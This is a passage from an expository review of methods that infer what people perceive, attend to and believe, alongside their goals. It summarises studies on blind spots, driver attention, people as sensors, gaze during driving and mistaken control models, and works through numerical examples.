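Bhatt and colleagues also reran the agents with the estimated ranges and angles and compared the new paths with the old ones. The average gap was at most about 6% on their normalised scale. Its standard deviation was more than twice the average in every test, so most paths were very close and a few were far off. A slightly wrong cone probably makes no difference unless it changes whether the agent notices an obstacle in time, in which case the agent may pass the obstacle on the other side.

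In all these tests, the learner was given everything except the quantity it was estimating. It had p and the policy when it estimated the range and angle, and it had the range, angle and policy when it estimated p. An error in any of the given quantities can distort the estimate, as the glass version of the pillar in the station hall shows. Suppose that the pillar is inside the woman's cone at 100 points and that she turns aside at 56 of them. With the earlier figures, she turns with probability 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), which equals 0.56 when p is 0.6. If the learner instead uses a policy in which she turns only 70% of the time when she notices a pillar, it will overestimate p as 0.78.

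The study also includes data from eight volunteers, but it doesn't estimate what they could see. They played a computer game in which they steered a robot through a field of still and moving asteroids. The goal was always visible, but they could see asteroids only within a cone-shaped field of view, which the researchers fixed at 45 degrees. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the players, including where they pointed the cone.

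The players spent 1.46% of their time dangerously near an obstacle (within 20 units). The network spent 4.64% of its time there. A version that Bhatt and colleagues call the model "without observation", which turned its camera at a constant speed instead of choosing where to look, spent 12.95%. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of learning where people look. It doesn't compare a learner that models people's limited view with one that assumes they see everything. The network also doesn't learn a reward, so we can't use it to infer how much the players minded a near miss compared with a delay.

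### Blind spots and slips

A single detection probability represents every miss as random. But some mistakes recur because a person cannot perceive one particular thing, and these need a different remedy. A driver who never sees cars to her left needs a mirror or a warning light, while a careless driver needs practice or reminders. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) try to separate these two kinds of mistake with their Generative Error Model.

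The model describes the state as a list of features and gives the person a set of blind spots b, the features that he can't perceive. He fills the gaps with assumptions, which produces an assumed state ŝ. He then takes the best action for that state, except that with probability η he acts at random. The learner knows the true state s_i and the action a_i for each record i, and calculates

P(b, η | data) ∝ P(b) P(η) Π_i Σ_ŝ P(ŝ | s_i, b) π*(a_i | ŝ, η)

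where π* is the best policy for someone who perceives everything.

Suppose a cook chooses 20 ingredients, with 15 possible actions at each step. Four of the choices should be salt, but he takes sugar for two of them and gets everything else right. If he acts at random 10% of the time, the probability of taking sugar by accident is 0.1 / 15, or less than 1%, each time. If he also can't tell the two jars apart, the probability is about 46%. The data therefore favour this blind spot over carelessness alone by about 1,200 to 1. If he had taken salt all four times and made two unrelated mistakes instead, the data would favour carelessness by about 16 to 1. The number of mistakes is the same in both cases, so the inference depends on which mistakes he makes.

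The researchers first tried this on a simulated agent that had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not perceive colour. After 100 records, the model gave a probability of 70% to the correct blind spot. It overestimated the noise, putting the rate of random actions at 40%, the highest value available, when the true rate was 10%. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that a higher noise level makes errors easier to account for. But if the rest of the model were exact, the estimate should be near 10%. The excess may therefore partly reflect differences between the trained agent's behaviour and the optimal policy that the model assumed.

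The noise term still helped. When the agent acted at random 30% of the time, a version of the model with noise fixed at 1% attributed the random actions to blind spots the agent didn't have.

The model can also estimate what someone assumes about a feature they can't perceive. The colour-blind agent acted as if the object were green about 80% of the time. The model can't distinguish between an agent that acts every time on an 80% belief that the object is green and one that assumes green eight times out of ten and red the other two.

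The second test used real people in a mock kitchen, and is one of the few studies here that looked for a limit of perception in human behaviour. Participants had two minutes to memorise three recipes and then made 25 dishes, with a one-minute reminder after every five. The recipes called for salt and sugar, but nothing in the kitchen showed which was which. About 24% of the 2,420 recorded actions were errors. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for about 7 percentage points of this, and forgetfulness and other slips for about 17.

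The learner considered all 470 possible sets of up to three unrecognisable ingredients among the kitchen's 14 locations. It identified exactly the right set, salt and sugar, about 30% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a random guess. Its best estimate of what people thought was in the salt's location was sugar. These results are good given how many other errors the data contained, but in most cases the learner missed one of the two jars or added a wrong one. Fixing the noise at 1% made the results much worse, while fixing it at 20%, close to the true level, made them only slightly better than estimating it.

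For this method to work, the learner must already know the best action in every state and have a label for each action that was an error. A recipe provides both, but in the park, whether walking to the far kiosk was an error depends on what the woman wants. The model also cannot represent someone who knows about a blind spot and investigates, for example by tasting the salt.

### What a driver leaves out

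Unlike a fixed blind spot, attention depends on what matters to the person's task. A driver overtaking on a motorway keeps track of the cars that could affect her and may not notice a car parked on the verge, though she would if it mattered. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer this selectivity from how someone drives.

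They build on a theory called value-guided construal, in which a person plans with a simplified version of the scene. The simplified scene, or construal C, contains only some of the objects. Leaving things out saves effort but may lead to a worse plan. A person may also have a habit of noticing or ignoring certain things. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not. The probability of a construal is

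P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H_λ(C))

V(C) is how well the plan based on C works in the real scene, |C| is the number of objects in C, and H_λ(C) adds a weight λ for each object of a given kind. A negative λ represents a bias towards ignoring that kind of object.

Suppose the overtaking driver considers three construals. The table gives the exponent for each, first with no bias and then with two strengths of bias against noticing the car in the passing lane.

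| What she keeps track of | How well the plan works | Exponent, no bias | Exponent, bias −20 | Exponent, bias −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead | 60 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The car ahead and the one in the passing lane | 90 | 88 | 68 | 58 |
| Both of those and the parked car | 90 | 87 | 67 | 57 |

With no bias, she almost always notices the car in the passing lane, and she ignores the parked car 73% of the time. With a bias of −20, she still misses the car in the passing lane only about once in 11,000 trips, but with a bias of −30, she misses it 67% of the time. A learner watching her drive therefore couldn't tell a bias of −5 from −20, because the danger outweighs both.

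To estimate λ, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the construals that could explain a trip:

P(actions | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s_1, λ) Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t)

Here the sum is outside the product over time, because the driver decides what to attend to once, at the start. In the cone model of Bhatt and colleagues, the sum is inside, because the agent notices or misses each obstacle separately at every step. Real drivers are somewhere in between, since they can overlook a cyclist for several seconds and then see him. Banerjee and colleagues leave changes of attention during a trip to future work.

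Their first experiments used a small grid of road with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Hitting a cone lost the driver 10 points, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip. On ice, the car had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases about each kind of object and gave the learner 125 trips from each. It recovered the biases about cones and ice well over a wide range. It was less accurate about parked cars because, as in the table above, even a driver with a strong tendency to ignore them usually notices one that could end the trip.

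They also asked whether ordinary IRL could explain such a driver with a suitable reward. In one scene, a driver with a bias against noticing ice drove over two icy patches between cones about equally often. The IRL learner was given the true reward for everything else and could add a bonus for driving on ice, as well as adjust the softmax parameter, the rate of random actions and the discount factor. The best policy it found was much more erratic than the driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly avoided the second patch. The full-view learner in the canteen could fit the man's choices perfectly with the wrong goal, but here a designer could have seen from the poor fit that something was wrong. Because the scene was picked for this purpose, the result doesn't show how often a poor fit would reveal the problem.

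The largest experiment used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The researchers chose scenes in which a car has to merge, give way or change lanes, so that ignoring the wrong vehicle could cause a crash. Calculating a new plan for every construal would take too long, so they hid all but one of the other vehicles from a neural network that could already drive. The biases concerned a vehicle's position, its heading and whether it was closing in. The learner reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving. Inference took about three and a half minutes per driver on a laptop, after an hour of preparation on a larger computer.

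The drivers whose attention the learner estimated were all simulated, although the other vehicles in these scenes followed the paths of real ones. The simulated drivers chose what to notice exactly as the learner assumed. Nobody has yet tested the method on human drivers, whose glances an eye tracker could record to check its estimates. The reward was known throughout, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest estimating it together with the biases next.

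### When the person sees what the learner cannot

If the learner knows what a person can see, it can use the person's actions to infer things it can't see itself. People did this in the food-cart experiment when they inferred the carts' positions from a student's path. Drivers do it when a car in the next lane brakes for no visible reason.

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, but a car in the next lane blocks its view. There is a 10% chance that someone is crossing. The driver of the other car brakes with 90% probability if she sees a pedestrian and with 5% probability otherwise. The table gives the probability that someone is crossing, depending on her view and whether she brakes.

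| The other driver's view | Someone is crossing, if she brakes | Someone is crossing, if she drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, and she never misses a pedestrian | 67% | 1.2% |
| Clear, but she misses 20% of pedestrians | 62% | 3.1% |
| Blocked by a lorry | 10% | 10% |

What the driver can see matters most when she drives on. Driving on is strong evidence that the crossing is clear if she never misses anyone, but it is no evidence if a lorry blocks her view. In that case, a learner that assumed she could see would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than eight.

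Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, gave this idea its name. They divide the hidden area into cells and update the probability that each cell is occupied with Bayes' rule, just as a robot would after a reading from a laser scanner:

P(cell occupied | action) ∝ P(action | cell occupied) P(cell occupied)

The researchers learned the first factor on the right from data, without modelling the driver's goals or beliefs. Five people each spent about an hour in a driving simulator, approaching a crossing where a pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop in half the trials, for a total of 1,440 encounters. The researchers grouped the drivers' speeds, accelerations and distances from the crossing into ten typical patterns, then counted how often each pattern occurred when each cell was occupied and when it was empty.

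They then scored the resulting maps against the truth on a scale where lower is better. Maps that used the driver's behaviour scored 0.169 on average, compared with 1.085 for standard maps. The advantage was largest at the start of a trial (0.218 against 1.863), before the driver had much time to react to anyone. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning where pedestrians usually are at this one crossing. By the end of a trial, the two scores were close, at 0.289 and 0.377.

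On real video from city streets, the results depended on what the driver was doing. Without information from the driver, the probability assigned to the pedestrian's true position was 0.064. The method raised it to 0.257 when the driver had stopped and to 0.080 when she was slowing down, but lowered it to 0.027 when she was moving at a steady slow speed and to 0.002 at a steady high speed. In steady driving, then, the method almost ruled out the place where the pedestrian actually was, which is a dangerous error for a car deciding whether to proceed. Afolabi and colleagues note that steady driving was rare in their sample, but their description of it as uninformative understates the problem.

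Steady driving is hard to interpret because a driver may keep the same speed on an open road or in a line of moving traffic. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a neural network that produces several possible maps of the space ahead of each driver, with a probability for each. For one driver at a steady speed, the network gave almost equal probabilities to traffic and to an open lane.

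The method also combines evidence from several drivers. It uses a rule that keeps conflicting evidence separate from a lack of evidence, and it reserves 5% of the weight from each driver for ignorance. If two stopped drivers each suggest an 80% probability that a cell is occupied, the combined probability is about 92%. The rule assumes that each driver provides independent evidence, so this figure is too high if the second driver stopped only because the first one did.

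At a busy real intersection without traffic lights, the new method classified 72.2% of hidden cells correctly, compared with 68.2% for a version of the 2017 method adapted to several drivers. But most hidden cells are empty, so the overall figures mainly reflect accuracy on empty cells. On occupied cells, the new method was right only 66.0% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the old one, which was more likely to classify a cell as occupied. For a driver waiting to turn, missing a hidden car is worse than predicting one that isn't there. The new method also still assumes full observability on a smaller scale, because it assumes that nothing blocks the visible drivers' view of the space just ahead of them.

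Later work has kept the idea but changed the form of the prediction. *Don't double it* (2026) points out that the method of Itkina and colleagues produces fixed-size maps from drivers' motion alone, without using the road layout. A successor, Scene Informer, instead takes a set of points in the hidden region and predicts whether a road user is at each point and, if so, where it will go.

A robot can also infer the presence of people it can't see from how visible pedestrians move. In *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to cross a simulated crowd of six people while seeing only 3 metres in each direction. During training, the robot's network learned to match its summary of the visible scene to a summary of the whole scene. It could thus learn, for example, that someone who slows down or swerves may be avoiding a person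 the robot can't see. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 91% of trials, compared with 79% to 82% for similar robots that didn't infer hidden people and 97% for one that saw everything.

Only part of this gain comes from inferring hidden people. Robots that saw everything but lacked the extra training steps succeeded in 83% to 87% of trials, less often than the new robot with its limited view, so the extra steps seem to improve navigation in other ways as well. In a small demonstration with a physical robot, three people suddenly turned right, and the robot correctly inferred that someone was hidden to the left.

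Knowing about hidden road users also affects what a learner infers about the goals of visible ones. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, assume that every driver balances reaching a destination, keeping away from others and saving effort, and that no driver could do better by changing only their own course. The learner then searches for the hidden vehicles' paths and all drivers' priorities that best explain the visible vehicles' movements. If a car brakes for a vehicle that the learner doesn't know about, the learner has to attribute the braking to the driver's priorities or to noise.

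In simulations with two visible agents and one hidden one, this learner estimated the visible agents' priorities more accurately than a learner that ignored the hidden agent. At a simulated junction, a car using the method stayed about a metre further from vehicles it couldn't see at first. The simulated drivers could all see one another, so the learner never had to account for a driver who might have missed something.

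In *Decision-Theoretic Learning of Human Perception in Uncertain Environments*, Alali, Lan and colleagues (2025) set out to infer a person's "perceptual parameter" from their movements. In the experiment, this parameter is the layout of a maze rather than the limits of the person's view. A rescuer searches the maze for injured people. Four cells may each be empty or contain a wall, and a fifth may be empty or contain an injured person, which gives 32 possible layouts. In every layout, the rescuer's sense of position is correct 90% of the time and otherwise off by one cell. The learner already knows how reliable the rescuer's percepts are and infers the layout.

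The rescuers were simulated, although the paper calls them human. For each layout, the researchers trained one network to act as the rescuer and another to predict the next percept. Because each rescuer trained in a single layout, it could learn where the walls and the injured person were, and its path could reveal them. The learner received the rescuer's noisy position readings but not its actions, so it summed over the possible actions at each step:

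P(percepts | layout) = Π_t Σ_a P(z_t | a, earlier percepts, layout) π(a | earlier percepts, layout)

Over ten trajectories from each layout, the method gave the correct layout a higher probability than two simpler methods did. One used the position readings without modeling how the rescuer chooses actions, and the other was a classifier trained on whole trajectories.

The researchers also varied the softmax parameter η, their equivalent of β, from 0.001 to 100. At very low values, the rescuer's choices are nearly random and carry little information about the maze. The learner did best at η = 10 and slightly worse at 100. Alali and colleagues suggest that the rule at 100 is so strict that it works less well when there is noise.

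## Estimating the view and the reward together

In the earlier examples, the learner was given either what the person could see or what she wanted. Often it is given neither. A driver who reads a screen for two seconds may be able to see her lane from the corner of her eye, or she may not mind drifting. A single fit can still recover both the view and the reward if they affect different parts of her behaviour.

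Suppose she gains 1 point per second from reading the screen and loses w × d² points per second when the car is d metres off-centre. While she reads, the variance of the error in her estimate of the car's position grows by q square metres per second. After t seconds, she is losing an average of w × q × t points per second to this error, and she looks back at the road when that loss reaches 1 point per second.

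If she looks back after two seconds, w × q must be 0.5. This fits a careless driver who sees little (w = 10, q = 0.05), but it also fits a careful driver who sees a lot (w = 50, q = 0.01). Their cars move differently. When she looks back, the careless driver's car is typically 32 cm from where she thinks it is, and the careful driver's is 14 cm away. A learner that records both the glances and the car's path can therefore tell the two drivers apart without knowing what either saw.

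### When the percepts are on record

The task is easier if the learner also knows what the demonstrator perceived. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, tried this on the Tiger problem. Their learner had to estimate how often the tiger was behind the left-hand door, how reliably the man heard it on each side, and how much he minded meeting it. It had a record of his actions and of every growl he heard. For a set of unknown parameters θ, Bayes' rule combines two kinds of evidence:

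P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × P(percepts | actions, θ) × P(actions | percepts, θ)

The percepts alone give evidence about his hearing, because he hears growls from the same side more consistently when his hearing is reliable. His actions give further evidence. If he opens a door after a single growl, he must either trust his hearing or have little fear of the tiger.

The researchers gave the learner 100 steps of simulated behaviour, or about 22 rounds of the game. Its estimate of hearing accuracy was typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 15 to 17 for the better of two methods that ignored the reasons for the man's actions. Its estimate of the tiger's reward started at −50 and ended, on average, at about −86, while the true value was −100. In a second test, a ticket-selling dialogue with 15 unknown parameters, the method again did better than the competing method but did not reach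 the expert's level.

This approach assumes that the expert knows the true model, including how well he hears. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) and *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) use language models to help estimate a POMDP, including its observation model and reward, so that an agent can plan with it. This related work aims to model an environment rather than one person's view of it.

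### A driver who looks away from the road

Nobody can record what a driver perceives. In *I See What You See*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2017) showed how to fit a sensor model and a reward without that record, using data from people who typed while driving on a motorway.

In their model, the state consists of the car's position in its lane, its angle to the lane and the angle of the steering wheel. At each step, 25 times a second, the driver turns the wheel and may move her gaze between the road and a display, which is either a head-up display, the instrument panel or the navigation screen. The learner knows how the car moves and assumes the driver knows this too.

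The driver perceives the car's position and angle with random error. The variance of this error, λ, depends on where she is looking, and the learner has to estimate it for each display. A large λ for the navigation screen would mean that she sees little of the lane while looking at the screen.

Because the model is linear and its noise is Gaussian, her belief is a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and a *Kalman filter* updates it exactly. For the position alone, if P is the variance of her prediction before the new percept, the update is

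K = P / (P + λ)

new estimate = prediction + K × (percept − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

Suppose her prediction has a standard deviation of 20 cm. If she looks at the road and her error there is 10 cm, K is 0.8 and her uncertainty falls to 9 cm. If she looks at a display from which she can judge the lane only to within 40 cm, K is 0.2 and her uncertainty falls only to 18 cm. The formula for the variance does not include the percept, so a learner with a gaze tracker can calculate how uncertain she is at every moment, for any candidate λ, without knowing what she perceived.

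The reward penalises the squares of the distance from the lane centre, the sideways speed, the steering angle and the steering speed. It also includes a constant value for looking at the display that the task requires, and a penalty when the driver moves her gaze. The expected square of the distance is the square of her estimate plus the variance of her belief, so uncertainty lowers her expected reward even when she thinks the car is centred. Looking back at the road is worthwhile because it reduces this uncertainty.

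The driver follows a maximum-causal-entropy policy, a softmax choice rule whose values take account of future choices. Under this policy, her steering varies randomly around the best response to her estimate of the car's position. Her gaze depends on her uncertainty, the reward for each place she could look, and how much she minds being off-centre.

The learner then adjusts the reward weights and the noise levels together by following gradients. For a reward weight, the gradient is the difference between the amount of a feature the model predicts and the amount in the record. If drivers spend more time looking at the display than the model predicts, the learner raises the reward for looking at it. For a noise level, the learner differentiates the Kalman filter's equations to find how a slight increase in noise would change the driver's uncertainty, and therefore the value of each choice.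 It averages over every percept possible under the current sensor model, so it doesn't need to know what the driver actually perceived. Schmitt and colleagues adapted this idea from Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD), which learns both the reward and how the world changes.

A driver's uncertainty depends on her whole history of glances, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers assumed that looking back at the road immediately restores the uncertainty she had when she last looked at it. The learner then has to track only the current glance, up to a limit of 7.5 seconds.

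### Typing at 110 kilometres an hour

Schmitt and colleagues recruited 17 drivers who had each completed at least two safety courses. They drove at 80, 90 and 110 km/h while adaptive cruise control managed the speed and the distance to the car ahead, so they only had to stay in the lane. In some periods they also typed 30 random digits, a task that took about 40 seconds and required glances at one of the displays. An infrared camera tracked their gaze. The experiment produced about four hours of data.

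The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and used it to predict the other half in five-second pieces. The table gives the median errors. The glance score measures how far the predicted distribution of glance durations is from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. For the car's movements, lower scores are better, and they can be negative.

| Method | Glance durations | Car's movements |
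|---|---|---|
| Learn the policy directly, without a reward | 0.64 | −7.00 |
| Guess the sensor model, then learn the reward | 0.55 | −8.58 |
| Estimate the sensor model from steering, then learn the reward | 0.28 | −8.52 |
| Estimate the sensor model and reward from steering, then relearn the reward | 0.27 | −8.56 |
| Estimate the sensor model and reward together from steering and glances | 0.25 | −8.58 |

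The guessed sensor model assumed that drivers perceived nothing of the lane while looking at a display. Such drivers would have to look back often, so the model predicted shorter glances and more frequent gaze switches than real drivers made with the head-up display and the instrument panel. Real drivers apparently perceived some of the lane while looking at these displays, or at least behaved as if they did.

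Estimating the sensor model halves the error, which accounts for most of the improvement. Estimating it together with the reward lowers the error further, from 0.27 or 0.28 to 0.25, a small but statistically significant difference.

The sensor model made almost no difference to predictions of where the car went. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that their equipment could not detect small changes in lane position, and that drivers also moved over for reasons missing from the model, such as a vehicle in the next lane. In the example at the start of this section, the car's movement distinguishes a careless driver from one who sees well, so a learner with a poor record of that movement must rely more on glances and on the model's assumptions.

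The fit also failed when the researchers tried to estimate λ for looking at the road. The two methods that fit steering noise and sensor noise at the same time became unbounded, meaning the parameters never settled on finite values. Both kinds of noise can produce the same wobble, so the researchers had to fix the sensor noise for looking at the road in advance, at a level that let a driver judge her position to within about 0.3 metres. They could still estimate the sensor noise for the displays because a driver's uncertainty changes as she looks away and back, while the model's steering noise does not follow that pattern.

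The joint method therefore estimates how much worse drivers see when they look away, given an assumption about how well they see when they look at the road. The study tested only the method's predictions. Nobody measured the drivers' peripheral vision or asked how much they minded drifting, so an error in one estimate could have compensated for an error in the other. Schmitt and colleagues suggest starting future fits from laboratory measurements of human senses.

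### A belief about someone else's belief

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to movements that don't follow linear equations, such as walking, reaching and turning a corner. *Inverse optimal control* is control engineers' name for largely the same problem as IRL, with costs in place of rewards. The learner observes only the movement, not the person's percepts or the commands her brain sends to her muscles.

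The learner cannot predict the next state from the present state alone, because the person acts on a belief formed from everything she has perceived so far. The learner therefore tracks a probability distribution over her possible beliefs and updates it as she moves.

Suppose a car is 20 cm to the right of the lane centre. The learner estimates that the driver perceives this distance as 20 cm, give or take 10. The driver corrects half of the distance she perceives, with a steering error of 5 cm, so the learner predicts that the car will move 10 cm to the left. It moves only 4 cm. Using Bayes' rule, the learner revises its estimate of the distance she perceived to 14 cm, give or take 7. The same calculation gives the probability of a 4 cm movement under the learner's current guess about her eyesight and costs. The learner multiplies these probabilities over the whole path to score that guess,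 and searches for the guess with the highest score.

An earlier version by Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, worked only for movements with linear dynamics. It assumed that noise grows with the size of a movement or signal, as it does in people. In their examples, they treated that noise as known and inferred only the costs.

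For curved movements, the exact calculation is intractable. Straub and colleagues replace the equations of motion with straight-line approximations around the recorded path and treat every belief as a bell curve. Using the recorded path also saves them from solving the whole planning problem again for each guess. A fit took about half a minute to two and a half minutes on one processor core. The approximation works poorly for beliefs with several separate peaks, such as a student's belief that the far parking spot holds either a Mexican truck or nothing. The method is therefore better suited to beliefs about how far away something is than to beliefs about which thing it is.

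The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in four tasks, with 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 trajectories per set. In the reaching and navigation tasks, the unknown parameters were the penalties for effort and for arriving at speed, the noise in the agent's movements and the noise in its perception. The table gives the median error as a proportion of the true value. The comparison method does not model limited perception.

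| Task | With a model of perception | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.11 means that a typical estimate was 11% too high or too low. These figures combine errors in the costs and the noise levels. In the reaching task, the comparison method did especially badly on the noise levels, so the figures don't measure how much better the learned costs were.

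Another test is more relevant to inferring what an agent wants. An agent in a partly dark room has to reach a target, and it judges its own position less accurately the further it is from a lamp. If the noise is 0.2 units for each unit of distance, the agent is uncertain by one unit when it is five units from the lamp. It therefore walks towards the lamp to find out its own position before turning back to the target, and an observer might think that it likes the light.

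In Straub and colleagues' detailed example, the agent had no preference for the light. Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, while the comparison method inferred that the agent wanted to be in that part of the room. The full-view learner made the same mistake about the woman who walked 20 metres to check a kiosk.

The results over 100 sets of parameters are less clear. Their method estimated the perceptual noise fairly accurately, while the comparison method failed completely at this. But the two methods did about equally well at estimating how much the agents liked the light, and the comparison method located the target more accurately. So a better estimate of a person's view doesn't always lead to a better estimate of the reward. The test doesn't show how often each method would wrongly infer a liking for the light, because all the agents liked it to some degree.

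### Catching fireflies with a mistaken map of the world

People may also be wrong about how the world works. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* assumes that an agent acts optimally under its own internal model, which may have the wrong reward, the wrong equations of motion or the wrong idea of how noisy the agent's senses are. The learner knows the true rules of the task and tries to infer the rules in the agent's model.

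The test task comes from neuroscience. A firefly blinks somewhere on a virtual plain and disappears. The agent steers towards where the firefly was and earns a reward if it stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to use the flow of the ground texture past its eyes to work out how far it has travelled.

Solving the POMDP again for every guess at the internal model would be slow, as it was for Choi and Kim, and some models are too slow even to simulate repeatedly. For this reason, *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions* could not fit its model of walking by numerical optimisation, so it took some parameters from earlier research and adjusted others by hand.

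Inverse rational control does most of the planning in advance by training one neural network on the whole range of possible internal models. The network takes a belief and parameters θ and returns the best action for an agent with those parameters. The belief comes from an extended Kalman filter, which can handle curved movements.

The learner can then use this network to fit a particular agent. It starts with a guess at θ and draws 50 sequences of percepts that the agent might have had, given its path and the guess. The filter turns each sequence into a series of beliefs. The learner then changes θ to increase

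Σ_t [log O(z_t | s_t; θ) + log π(a_t | b_t; θ)]

averaged over the 50 sequences, and repeats the process. The second term favours parameters under which the agent's actions make sense. The first requires the imagined percepts to be plausible in the true state.

With 500 trajectories of 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. The paper shows this result only in a graph, without reporting numerical errors or comparing the method with another. The agent was simulated and came from the same family of agents the network was trained on. The method requires a record of the agent's actions, while the method of Straub and colleagues does not.

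### Fits to human movement

Tracking a moving dot with a computer mouse illustrates why estimating someone's view requires a model of what they want. Researchers have used such tasks to measure eyesight quickly, fitting a Kalman filter to the mouse's position as if it showed only where the person thought the dot was. The resulting estimates of visual uncertainty were highly correlated with those from standard vision tests, but much larger.

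Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, attribute the gap to two things the filter leaves out: the hand is unsteady, and moving it takes effort. Together these make the mouse lag behind the dot even when the person sees it perfectly. In a model without these factors, the lag can only be explained by poor eyesight. Their model uses the same tracking record to estimate visual uncertainty, hand noise, how strongly the person avoids effort, and the person's beliefs about how the dot moves. On data from three published experiments, it explained people's movements far better than models of perception alone.

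This is some of the best human evidence for a joint fit, because standard vision tests provide an outside check on the estimated view. There is no similar check on the estimate of how much people minded the effort of moving the mouse. Their goal was also obvious, so the learner didn't have to infer it.

A related method handles single actions, such as a throw. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to stand in for the person's decision, much as inverse rational control does. Training takes about ten minutes, and fitting 60 trials then takes about ten seconds. In *Bayesian inference of perceptual uncertainty, behavioral costs, and prior beliefs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) applied this approach to people throwing beanbags at targets. They attributed consistent undershooting or overshooting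 to costs and unsteady movement, and changes over the session to what people had learned about the targets' distances.

### Wrong about the controls

A person with a perfect view can still do the wrong thing because she misunderstands what her actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study this case in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. They model the user as seeing the whole state but planning with a mistaken version of T, the rule for how actions change the world.

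They estimate the mistaken rule first and then the reward. The learner observes the user performing tasks with known rewards and finds the version of T under which the user's actions would have been sensible. It then uses that version to infer the user's goals in new tasks. They say their algorithm could in principle learn T when the rewards are unknown, but that in practice this usually makes the right version too difficult to find.

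Even with known rewards, one task is not enough to learn what a user believes each button does. If she always tries to reach the same spot, the learner can explain anything she does by supposing she thinks every button takes her there. Different tasks rule this out, because the same button can't lead to every destination.

In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the reward from users who misunderstood the controls, while the two-stage method succeeded. A version of SERD that estimated the reward and the user's beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. This is a reason to be cautious about joint estimation in general. When a designer can arrange some tasks with known goals, it may be better to use them to learn about the person before estimating the reward.

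Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The learner inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. To help them, it estimated where a player expected a button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

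The improvement is real, but the study can't confirm what the players believed. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player and would help one who sees perfectly well but reacts late. Slow reactions were not part of the learner's model, so it could not infer that explanation. The assistance worked without information about a player's goal, but it inferred only where the player wanted the craft to go next, so the study does not test whether the method recovers human rewards.

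### Telling a false model from a limited view

The two kinds of error often lead to different behaviour, because a false model shifts the average stopping point while a limited view mainly widens the spread. Suppose a firefly is 4 metres away and a player moves at 1 metre per second. If she believes she moves at 1.25 metres per second and ignores the passing ground, she will stop after 3.2 seconds, 0.8 metres short, every time. A player who knows the controls but senses her own movement poorly will stop short on some trials and overshoot on others.

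The two cases also differ in whether the person looks for more information. Someone who knows that she can't see well will slow down, listen again or walk towards the lamp, while someone with a false model trusts it and has no reason to check. Another test is to remove the fog, which should correct the errors of the person who couldn't see. A lunar lander pilot who misjudges gravity will still crash if there is no time to recover.

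The distinction between a limited view and a false belief is less clear when people rely on their expectations because they can sense little. A player who can barely perceive her own speed may assume her usual speed, and then she too will stop short every time. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* models people as combining what they sense with an expectation about how a joystick responds, and fits both the expectation and the weight people gave it separately for each sensory condition. In such a model, a limited view is one cause of the false belief.

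A false model can also look exactly like a different reward. *Learning vs. minding* gives a formula for someone who is trying to hold an unstable object in place. If the object drifts away at rate a, and one unit of control changes its speed by one unit, the strength of her corrections is

K = εa + √(ε²a² + q/r)

Here ε is the share of the instability that she has learned about, q is how much she minds the object being out of place, and r is how much she minds effort. Suppose a = 1. Someone who has learned about all of the instability (ε = 1) and has q/r = 3 makes corrections of strength 3. So does someone who has learned about only half of it (ε = 0.5) and has q/r = 6. Their movements are identical, although the second person minds errors twice as much relative to effort. This helps explain why Reddy and colleagues wanted tasks with known rewards.

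### More people, and a view that depends on the reward

Recent work extends joint fitting to people who share control with a machine or with one another. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) estimates a person's costs and noise levels from recorded movements, then uses both to adjust a machine that helps with the same movement. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) aims to recover the costs of each of several players whose movements affect one another, along with the noise in the shared system.

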